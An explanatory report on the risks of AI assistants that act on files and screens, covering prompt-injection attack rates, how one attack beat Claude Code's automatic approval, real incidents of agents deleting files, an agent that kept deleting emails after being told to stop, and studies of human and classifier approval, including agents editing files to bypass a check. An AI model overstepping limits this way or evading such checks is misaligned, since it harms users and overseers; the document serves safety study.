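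File-level assistants face an older version of the problem. After a program checks a path but before it opens the file there, someone can replace that file with a link to another. Operating systems have developed protections over decades, such as letting a program keep using the same file even if its path later points to a different one. Web pages have no equivalent, because a browser can't freeze a page while a model processes it.

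### Two conditions, and a prompt the user pasted in

Anthropic tells Cowork users that two conditions "must be true" for a prompt injection to succeed. Claude must be able to read information from outside the user's *trust boundary* (the sources she considers safe and controls), and it must be able to take actions that could harm her. Anthropic then makes the weaker claim that attacks become "more difficult" if one condition is missing.

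The argument is useful because it turns a vague danger into two questions about settings, which are what the assistant can read and what it can do. An assistant that reads strangers' web pages but can't send or change anything might still mislead the user with a false summary, but it can't pay anyone. An assistant that can access a bank account but reads only the user's own notes gives a stranger no obvious way to slip it instructions.

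Both conditions are harder to judge than they look. The risk of prompt injection depends on who wrote the text, not who owns the folder it is in. Anthropic says personal files might fall inside the boundary, and the employee would probably put her receipts folder there, even though shops wrote the receipts.

A tool that seems only to read can meet the second condition. To fetch a web page, an assistant sends an address, and a hijacked assistant could put private information in that address. Anthropic limits Cowork's page-fetching tool to search results and addresses the user has shared, which removes much of this risk.

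The leak through an approved domain fits the argument well, since Claude read a stranger's file and could upload data. Anthropic's February 2026 exercise fits less well, because an employee gave Claude the instructions directly by pasting in a colleague's supposedly routine prompt. Claude read nothing from outside the boundary to receive them, so the first condition, taken literally, was not met, yet Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

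The condition could still apply if it counted any text the user didn't write as untrusted. The prompt would then qualify, but the software would have no way to know that. Anthropic says that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. In a sense, the employee acted as a confused deputy before Claude did, by letting a stranger use her authority.

The second condition holds up better, because the file and network limits would have stopped the theft no matter who wrote the prompt. The exercise is therefore a good reason to rely more on limiting what the assistant can do than on separating trusted text from untrusted text.

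Published attack rates usually leave out attacks hidden in prompts that users paste in from emails or forums. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in a terminal, assumes that the attacker has no access to the user's input, so its results don't measure this risk.

After the exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt on Slack to discuss it, until someone pointed out that some of the company's own agents read Slack. The staff then added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

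### The Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, ten times each, on the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on 17 July 2026. A successful attack would have done something irreversible outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

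| Product and mode | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with automatic approval | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% |
| Claude Code, without permission checks | Average of Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% |
| Codex, with automatic approval | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, with full access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

The Codex figures correspond to 42 successful attacks in 720 runs with automatic approval and 137 in 720 without it, so automatic approval stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. On Claude Code, almost no attacks succeeded even without automatic approval, so the low rates there come mainly from the models.

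In some tasks the assistant received results as text, and in others it worked in a browser through screenshots. Attack rates differed between the two, and Anthropic specifically notes that OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks. The Claude models with automatic approval had an attack rate of zero on both.

The comparison has several limits. Anthropic paid for it and published the results. Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, so the test didn't cover safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of its automatic approval shortly before Anthropic published. The attacks were developed against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, which might make them harder for newer Claude models to resist than for GPT-5.6 Sol, or easier if Anthropic had since trained against similar weaknesses.

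A result of zero is also less precise than it seems. If all 720 runs were independent, a true success rate of 0.4% would produce no successes about 5% of the time. But the ten runs of each scenario repeat much the same attack. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the true rate could be as high as 4%.

The zero applies only to those attacks. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 27 August 2026) describes a different attack by Johann Rehberger, who says it beats automatic approval 80% of the time. It relies on Claude Code running harmful code from a downloaded archive without detecting it. In a few cases, the automatic check blocked Claude's attempt to stop the code. Rehberger was looking for a weakness in one product, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do than replaying a fixed set of attacks.

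### Rates for coding, browsers and the screen

Anthropic publishes separate figures for each kind of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, gives these results:

| Work and attacker | Attempts per scenario | Success without added safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, standard attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
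| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Screen control | 200 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

The coding and screen-control tests used Shade, an automated attack tool from the security firm Gray Swan that improves its attacks through practice. These tests added filters that inspect incoming content as a safeguard. The browser test used attacks prepared against Opus 4.7, and its safeguards included both the filters and automatic approval.

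Two tests in the same document give opposite rankings of file-level work and screen control. The ranking depends on the attacks and scenarios, so neither test shows that one is inherently safer. File-level work appears far more dangerous in the table, but screen control was riskier in the second test, a benchmark that Gray Swan maintains and built from public competitions, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. After 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases on the screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other work with tools.

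The coding rates are also a poor measure of Fable 5.1 itself, because Anthropic passes requests that trigger a filter for dangerous cybersecurity content to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and every successful attack was against it. The rates still describe the product, since users get the same substitution. They also show that a safeguard against dangerous cybersecurity content can make the product more vulnerable to attack.

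For other companies' models, the benchmark gives only overall figures. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among them, with attackers succeeding 9.2% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic reports only models that weren't targets in the competitions, because attacks tend to work best on the models they were designed for. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses Shade to test a different model, similarly advises caution about comparisons because Shade learned its attacks on Claude.

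Scores also go out of date quickly. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's September document gives 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts. By then, the benchmark had gained 670 attacks and nine scenarios, and testers had begun to include the switch to older models. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

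### From one attempt to many

A rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, and it is about what the benchmark found for a single attempt on Fable 5.1. But an assistant may meet many attacks. If each succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Hostile items read | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% |
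|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | over 99.9% |

Here *n* is the number of hostile items, not the number of files. If one of the employee's 120 receipts contains an attack, her risk is *p*, because the other 119 are harmless. If an assistant handles 50,000 emails and attachments a year and one in 500 is hostile, it encounters 100 attacks. If each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5%.

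The independence assumption doesn't account for how unevenly attacks succeed across scenarios. In the first coding test with filters on, 2.05% of attempts worked. If every attempt had that chance independently, 200 attempts per scenario would succeed at least once in about 39 of the 40 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 18. The same average can come from attacks that work often in a few scenarios and almost never in many others.

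This matters most when an attacker sends one email to many people. An average success rate of 0.1% could mean that every attack works once in 1,000 tries, or that one attack in 1,000 works every time and the rest never do. In either case, someone who picks an attack at random and sends it to 1,000 inboxes will have one victim on average. But in the first case, there is a 63% chance of at least one victim, while in the second, there is a 0.1% chance that everybody is harmed and a 99.9% chance that nobody is.

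Real attackers don't have to pick an attack at random. Anyone can install Claude Code, practise on their own computer, where nobody else will notice the failures, and send only the attack that worked. The victim then faces the success rate of the attacker's best attempt, which was 80% in Rehberger's case. Anthropic argues that its tests with Shade are harsher than real life, because outsiders don't know the exact set-up they are attacking and repeated attempts make detection more likely. That is true when the attacker makes those attempts on the victim's own assistant.

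## Damage without an attacker, and what can be undone

An assistant can destroy files even when everything it reads is harmless. Suppose the employee tells her assistant to "clean up" the receipts folder, meaning that it should give the scans sensible names. Three different things could go wrong:

- *Misunderstanding the request.* The assistant takes "clean up" to mean removing clutter and deletes the blurred scans. Its command works as intended, but she never wanted that. A clearer request would have prevented the loss.
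- *A faulty command.* The assistant sets out to rename the scans, but its script gives two receipts the same name and one replaces the other. Clearer wording wouldn't have helped, though a check on the number of files would have revealed the problem.
- *Going beyond the request.* The assistant renames the scans correctly, then decides to file the expense claim as well, using a password it found in another folder. Only an enforced limit reliably prevents this.

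### Files lost to faulty commands

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, destroyed a user's files in July 2025 while trying to move them. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) describes how Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked it to rename a folder and move the contents into a new subfolder. The command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. When the Windows "move" command gets a destination that doesn't exist, it renames the file instead. Each file therefore took the same new name and replaced the one before it, until only the last was left. The agent then tried and failed to recover the others from the subfolder, which had never existed. Gupta concluded that the agent should have checked for the subfolder before moving anything.

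Google's Antigravity, another coding agent, wiped a user's entire drive that November. The user, a Greek photographer, was building a program to sort his pictures by rating, according to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025). He needed to clear a server's cache before restarting it, and Windows Central reports that he asked the agent to do it. The AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive* records that the agent ran "rmdir /s /q d:\", a command that deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The path pointed to the top of the D: drive instead of the project's folder. The files bypassed the Recycle Bin and recovery largely failed, but he had most of them on another drive. He had been using a mode that runs commands without the user's approval, and he accepted part of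 the blame.

In February 2026 the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and allowed it to delete temporary Office files. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that it deleted a folder of more than 15,000 photos taken over 15 years. Landymore, in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, quotes Claude's explanation that its script had deleted a folder it thought was separate and empty. The photos weren't in the Trash, and Time Machine didn't help. Apple's support staff then pointed Davidov to an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he restored the photos.

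In September 2026, Claude Code caused a larger loss by following *junctions*, Windows links that look like folders but lead to other locations. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, a developer had asked for 11 repairs to some data-analysis software and told the agent to work on copies and leave the live files alone. The last repair involved replacing an old test copy, which contained 614 junctions leading back to the live files. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains that Claude's clean-up script had a safeguard against following symbolic links, but junctions are a different type of link, so the script followed them. In 103 seconds it deleted 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the test copy.

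An AI assistant can delete important files even during a trivial job. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that in November 2026 Claude deleted William Baude's syllabus and a year of his lecture notes. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox.

Most of these accounts began as users' own posts, and people are more likely to share a disaster than a routine success, so the accounts don't show how often such losses happen. They are better evidence of how losses happen, although the agents themselves generated some of the explanations, which may misdescribe the cause. The Antigravity case is stronger evidence because the command itself is on record.

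Agents can also be wrong about whether the data is gone. According to The Register, when Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database in summer 2025, the platform said it couldn't restore the data, but the customer restored it with a rollback. A user who has just lost files should therefore stop the assistant and look for surviving copies herself.

### Overreach, and mistakes on the screen

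Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her Gmail account in February 2026. It had behaved well in a small practice inbox, so she had little warning when it began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails in her real one. TechRadar reports that it carried on after she told it to stop. However it had interpreted her original request, it was exceeding her instructions from that point on. Archived emails stay in the account, and Gmail normally keeps deleted ones for 30 days, so the emails were probably recoverable.

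Assistants that control the screen tend to make smaller mistakes, because they click one thing at a time. When the agent in Zhou and colleagues' Audacity test wrongly reported that it had exported a file, its labels were still correct, so someone with the project open could have exported it again. Jiang and colleagues saw an advert load under an agent's pointer on the Forbes homepage, which would have been even easier to recover from, by closing the page.

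The same slip matters more in a bank's or an employer's system. If the accounting window shifts and the assistant clicks "Submit" instead of "Save draft", the claim goes to the finance department, and closing the window doesn't withdraw it.

### What it takes to undo an action

A user can undo an action if everything it changed was saved beforehand. For example, if a script misnames the files in a receipts folder, the user can restore them from a copy of the folder, but can't use that copy to unsend an email the script sent.

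The saved copy also has to survive the action. Many programmers keep a project's history in Git, a version-control program that stores it in a hidden folder inside the project. In the junction accident, Claude's script deleted most of that hidden folder too. Git's index still listed 7,221 files, but the contents were gone.

| Action | What it changes | Saved state that would cover it |
|---|---|---|
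| Renaming a file | The name, and any link that depends on it | A list of the old and new names |
| Overwriting a file | The contents | An earlier copy or version |
| Deleting a file | The file itself | The bin, if the file went there, or a backup |
| Syncing a change to a cloud service | The copies on the server and on every linked device | The service's own store of old versions and deleted files |
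| Sending a message | The recipient's inbox, and what the recipient knows | None |
| Paying | The payee's account and the bank's records | None |

Renaming can overwrite a file when two files end up with the same name, as two receipts from the same day might. On a Mac, Python's standard rename function replaces an existing file without warning. A list of the old names won't bring the lost receipt back, because its contents are gone.

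A synced folder isn't a backup merely because it exists in several places, since a deletion on one computer soon reaches the others. But the syncing service may keep deleted files, which is how Davidov and Baude got theirs back. According to Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com*, users can recover files deleted on any device within the last 30 days, but not files they have permanently removed. An employee who doesn't reopen her receipts folder until the end of the quarter may be too late to recover files deleted from it.

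Some services let people recall a message or request a refund. These new actions may make up for the original one, but they often need someone else's cooperation. The recipient may already have read a recalled email. The employee may be able to withdraw a mistaken claim, but her manager will still have seen it.

An office job usually mixes both kinds of step. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with operating systems and finds that agents lack *transactions*, which ensure that either all the steps in a group take effect or none do. If the receipts job fails at the claim, nothing automatically reverses the renaming. The paper proposes logging each step before it runs, as databases do, so that software can undo the steps that are reversible. One problem it leaves open is how to properly define rollback for effects that have already left the sandbox.

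### Backups, checkpoints and deletion prompts

The most dependable protection is a backup on storage that the assistant can't change. The photographer's files survived on an ordinary second drive only because the faulty command named D: instead of that drive. An assistant that runs with all her permissions can usually delete a backup on any drive she leaves connected. A backup also covers only what existed when she made it, so with weekly backups she could lose up to a week's work.

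Version control saves more often and lets the user restore a single file. But it records a version only when someone tells it to, so it can't restore changes made since the last one. It also needs a copy elsewhere, such as on GitHub, as other programmers told the developer in the junction case.

Some assistants save *checkpoints* so that the user can return to an earlier moment. In the products that Li and colleagues surveyed, documented checkpoints rewind the code and the conversation. How much this helps depends on which changes the software records. If it saves a copy of a file only when the assistant's own editing tool is about to change that file, a script that alters 120 files in one command may leave no earlier versions to restore. Rewinding the conversation without the files could cause new errors, because the model would then work from outdated information about the folder. Restoring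 local files also would not undo the claim in the accounting system.

Deletion prompts, like the one in Cowork, give the user a chance to stop a loss before it happens. Such a prompt would have been useful in the Antigravity accident, because a user clearing a cache wouldn't expect a request to delete a whole drive.

A safeguard that checks only for deletions would have missed the Gemini accident, because the agent destroyed the files by moving them and never ran a delete command. A permission prompt can also repeat the assistant's mistake. If Claude wrongly concludes that a folder is empty and asks for permission to remove an empty folder, most people will agree. In a useful prompt, the software would count the files and show the number. Davidov would then have seen "15,000 photos".

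An assistant's clicks may not trigger these prompts. Anthropic warns that screen control doesn't go through the permission checks that apply to Claude's other work in Cowork. It advises users to back up important files and give Claude a dedicated working folder. These precautions are more reliable than prompts because they work whatever the assistant does.

### Trying actions on a copy of the desktop

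Copying a folder of receipts takes seconds, but an assistant that controls the screen changes more than files. It opens windows, fills in forms and alters data that programs hold in memory. Undoing all of this requires a saved copy of the whole running desktop. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system that copies a desktop quickly enough to do so before a risky step.

TClone keeps the user's desktop in a *container*, an isolated environment that is lighter than a virtual machine because it shares the real computer's operating system kernel. The software that draws the windows runs inside the container too, so each copy has its own windows, pointer and clipboard. Copying works as follows:

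1. TClone briefly freezes the desktop and records which programs are running, how they relate to each other and which files they have open.
2. It creates a second container and rebuilds the same programs there.
3. It lets both desktops use the same memory and files at first. When one of them changes something, the system gives that desktop a private copy of the affected piece. This technique, called *copy-on-write*, avoids duplicating data that neither side has changed.
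4. It unfreezes the original, which the user can go on using, and writes a permanent record to disk in the background.

With TClone, the assistant works in a copy of the desktop. If it makes a mistake, the user or the software discards the copy or returns it to an earlier version. If it succeeds, TClone can replace the original desktop with the copy or merge in selected files, and the user can approve any conflicting changes. An assistant can also try several approaches in separate copies and keep the best.

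Huang and colleagues ran TClone on an ordinary desktop PC with 32 GB of memory. It copied a desktop up to 4.9 times as fast as KVM, a standard system for virtual machines, and up to 3.4 times as fast as CRIU, a tool that saves and restores running programs. When 16 copies existed at once, copying took about 10 seconds, compared with more than 50 for CRIU. Whole tasks finished up to 1.9 times as fast as with KVM and 1.5 times as fast as with CRIU, a smaller gain because the model's processing time stays the same. These tests measured speed and memory use, so they don't show how many accidents TClone would reverse in practice.

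Huang and colleagues also measured how much of the computer an agent needs. Their test machine exposed over 100,000 files and more than 400 system calls (requests a program can make to the operating system). On tasks such as browsing and coding, the agent used about a quarter of the system calls and orders of magnitude fewer files than were available. People doing the same tasks also used only a small part of what was available. Most of the unused files were presumably parts of the operating system and its programs rather than private documents, but an assistant running with the user's permissions could have read or damaged any file the user could.

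TClone uses this finding to restrict the copies. It records which files and system calls each program uses while a person operates the program, and allows the agent only those. This is a practical form of least privilege for many ordinary programs, but the recordings are incomplete because agents also run scripts and automation tools that people don't. Jobs such as installing software or changing system settings need separate rules.

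The condition *C* ⊆ *S* still applies. TClone can't take back an email or a payment, and several copies working in parallel could each submit the same expense claim. TClone closes outside connections when it makes a copy, but programs can open new ones. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest restricting the copy's network access, delaying outside actions, or asking the user before they take effect. TClone is also a research prototype that needs a modified Linux kernel, so the employee can't install it on her Mac or Windows PC.

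### Which route is easier to undo

File-level work is usually easier to undo because the user can first copy everything the assistant should be changing. If the employee connects a folder of copied scans and a script ruins them all, she only has to copy them again. An assistant that controls the screen more often changes records that belong to someone else, such as her employer's accounts, and no copy of her computer includes those.

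The order reverses when a program on the screen lets you undo an action and the equivalent command does not. Deleting a scan in the file manager normally sends it to the bin, while a delete command usually removes it at once. A spreadsheet program can undo the last few edits, but a script that rewrites the same file leaves no undo history. Commands also act on far more files before anyone can react, as happened in the 103-second accident.

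A file-level assistant's changes are usually easier to undo, but it also loses this advantage once its commands reach beyond the disk, for instance by uploading a file or changing a live database. A screen-controlling assistant that only edits a draft, on the other hand, may make only changes that the user can reverse. The saved draft is the last reversible step in the expense claim, so the employee could have the assistant stop there and click "Submit" herself.

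## How much to approve in advance

An assistant's *autonomy* here means the amount of work it does between human checks. An assistant renaming 120 files has very little autonomy if an employee has to approve each rename, and a lot if she approves the whole job in advance. Approving everything at the start means a mistake could affect every file before she looks.

### What a user needs to know to approve something

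| Request | What the user sees | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | The path and the new content | What the file is for, and whether the new content is right |
| Run a command | The text of the command | The command language, and what any script it starts will do in this folder |
| Click | A position on the screen | What is at that position now, and what it does |
| Use a program | The program's name | Everything her login allows there |
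| Follow a plan | A description in ordinary words | What she wants done |

A request to edit a file is fairly easy to judge because it contains the change, but a request to run a command may not show what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two project folders in which an agent proposes the same command to clear out old build files. In one folder, the command deletes only those files, but in the other it also deletes the source code and the project's history, because a build file there defines "clean" differently. Even an expert couldn't tell from the command alone which would happen. Similarly, the employee can't tell from a request to run "python3 rename.py" what the script will do to her receipts.

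*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions ran without user review, often because the user had turned off approval prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports had both problems.

Approving each click would be impractical, since filling in one form can take dozens. Claude and Codex ask for permission to use the whole program. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex sends these requests to the user even when a model handles her other approvals. The question looks easy to the employee because she knows her accounting program, but saying yes approves every later click in it, including one on "Submit".

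### Permission prompts and plans

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Anthropic attributes the high approval rate to *approval fatigue*, in which people who see many prompts stop paying attention to them.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users have stopped paying attention. Most requests are probably harmless, and an alert user would approve those too. OpenAI uses a model to review similar requests, and boredom can't affect its reviews. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample in which the model approved 713 of 720 requests.

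Users' settings are better evidence that people tire of prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either turned these checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for a command.

Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents before it starts work. They may be reading plans more carefully, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Someone might reject a plan because they want a simpler approach, so the 39% doesn't show that users would spot a dangerous step.

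Plans suit the way people already supervise agents. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents why they step in. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

For the receipts, a plan might read, "Rename each scan by purchase date, number any duplicates and delete nothing." The employee can judge that without reading code, and can see whether the assistant took "clean up" to mean deleting the blurred scans. The plan wouldn't reveal a bug in the script, though. Gemini CLI's plan to create a subfolder and move the files into it was sensible, but the agent still destroyed them.

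### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic compared human reviewers with automatic approval in a study of 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

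The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Automatic approval blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that the testers had approved. It would have allowed only 6 that the testers stopped. So 110 commands got past both, and adding the testers to automatic approval would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also got worse as they saw more prompts, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the decline, but not why they missed about 83% near the start. Some may not have understood the commands, or may have assumed they couldn't do real harm in a test environment.

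That artificial setting is the study's main weakness. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose by clicking "approve". Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to justify making automatic approval the default in Claude Code. The experiment counted only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100%. A full comparison would also need to include how often each side blocked harmless commands.

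Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic approval. A model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

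The figures can still illustrate how much step-by-step approval might help with the receipts. Suppose the assistant asks about each of the 120 renames, and one at a random point would overwrite another scan. If the employee caught such errors 17% of the time in the first 50 prompts and 5% of the time after that, her chance of stopping this one would be about 10%. She might do better with her own receipts than the testers did with somebody else's code, or worse, because one wrong file name among 120 is much less conspicuous than a clearly dangerous command.

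### When people understand the question

People did much better in an experiment that described actions in everyday language. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) analysed the decisions of 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised an assistant through a simulated day, which took about 11 minutes on average. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

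Participants who reviewed all 18 actions themselves blocked 59.6% of the overreach. A second group saw only the ten actions a model passed on to them, including all seven cases of overreach, and blocked 53.9%. Reducing the prompts therefore didn't make people noticeably more vigilant, although 18 prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue.

Each member of a third group set one rule in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The choices were "allow", "ask" and "never". This group blocked about 40% of the overreach, the least of any group. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw.

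Yan's 59.6% isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 13.6%, because nearly two in five of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Some of the approvals may also have been deliberate. Of the participants who had to approve each action themselves, 88% let the assistant phone the airport, which many people would find helpful. But the gap suggests that people review actions better when they can understand the consequences from the description.

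Surveys of software workers suggest that being careful about an agent's output doesn't make people careful about its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, which was not significantly different. Developers who had heard of security incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who hadn't (70% vs. 43%), and adjusting for how much they used agents barely changed the result.

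In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe themselves generously in surveys, so the true figures are probably worse. However, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

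Users can also supervise an agent by watching it work and interrupting when needed. According to Anthropic, experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the longest unsupervised stretches had passed 40 minutes by early 2026. This supervision depends on the user noticing problems, which gets harder as the agent works faster.

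### How automatic approval works

Automatic approval, which Anthropic calls auto mode, gives the decision to a second model. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, each action goes through the following steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a check. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit almost any code.
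2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because programmers can review them through version control.
3. Everything else, including commands and web requests, goes to a *classifier*, a model whose only job is to allow or block. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking. If that flags the action, the classifier reasons through the case before deciding.
4. If it blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and can try a safer way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software returns to manual approval.

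The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the results of the tools. Claude's explanations therefore can't influence its decisions, and instructions planted in a file don't reach it directly. But it sometimes lacks information it needs. If Claude deletes a job called "abc123", the classifier's input doesn't show whether Claude found that name in a search or made it up.

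Anthropic instructs the classifier to interpret consent narrowly. For instance, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. By the same rule, a request to "clean up" the receipts folder shouldn't authorise a command that deletes the blurred scans. File edits are less well protected, because step 2 relies on version control, which a folder of receipts rarely has.

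Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that later versions start in it on every plan. In late October, Anthropic also began making it the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Its published tests cover only Claude Code, so they provide little direct evidence about office work, where the dangerous action may be an email instead of a command.

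### What the automatic check misses

Published miss rates range from under 6% to 81%, depending mostly on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent evaluation of Claude Code, reports the highest rate.

| Test | What the check had to stop | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real actions in which Claude went too far | 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
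| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Unauthorised actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 planted commands | 11% |
| Apollo Research for Anthropic, before and after changes | Artificial attacks | 12%, then 7% |

The 17% figure is the most realistic of Anthropic's results because the actions came from its employees' real sessions. But it represents only about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent.

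The 17% also reflects a choice about how often to interrupt people. The quick first stage missed only 6.6% of those actions, but it wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but let more of the dangerous actions through. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks looking for attacks that the classifier would miss. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and Apollo retested it, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. On those, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The fall from 12% to 7% covers both these attacks and the ones Apollo had shared. The 17% came from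 a different kind of case, so the fall doesn't continue from it.

Ji and colleagues wrote tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the risk was not. More than a third of the changes that Claude made were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. When an expected command wasn't available, agents often edited a file to get the same result. Even when actions did reach the classifier, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the harder tasks, not to an error in either figure.

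Some misses happen because the danger is in the tool a command runs rather than in the command itself. Wu, Chen and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Under Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% of them ended in harm. However, the test used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so the result doesn't measure the product Anthropic sells.

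Their alternative, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no internet access. It then gives a model a short report of what changed, and keeps the result only if the model approves. Harm fell to 7.8%. The same model blocked 61.8% of harmless versions of the tasks without the report, and only 1.0% with it. Caper can't test an email or a payment this way, because the only way to observe the real effect is to let it happen.

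Willison accepts that a model does better than a tired user clicking "OK", but points out that 11% of the planted commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation. He would rather keep the agent away from any data or tools that could cause harm.

### OpenAI's version

In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, its equivalent for Codex, which relies more on the sandbox. Of 10,000 actions in OpenAI's illustrative sample, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode. Auto-review rejected seven of them, and Codex found a safer way to continue after four of those rejections, so three reached the user.

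Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review stopped 90.3% of the artificial cases of overreach in their tests. Like Anthropic's figures, this one comes from the vendor, and the two companies used different cases, so the results don't show which check is better.

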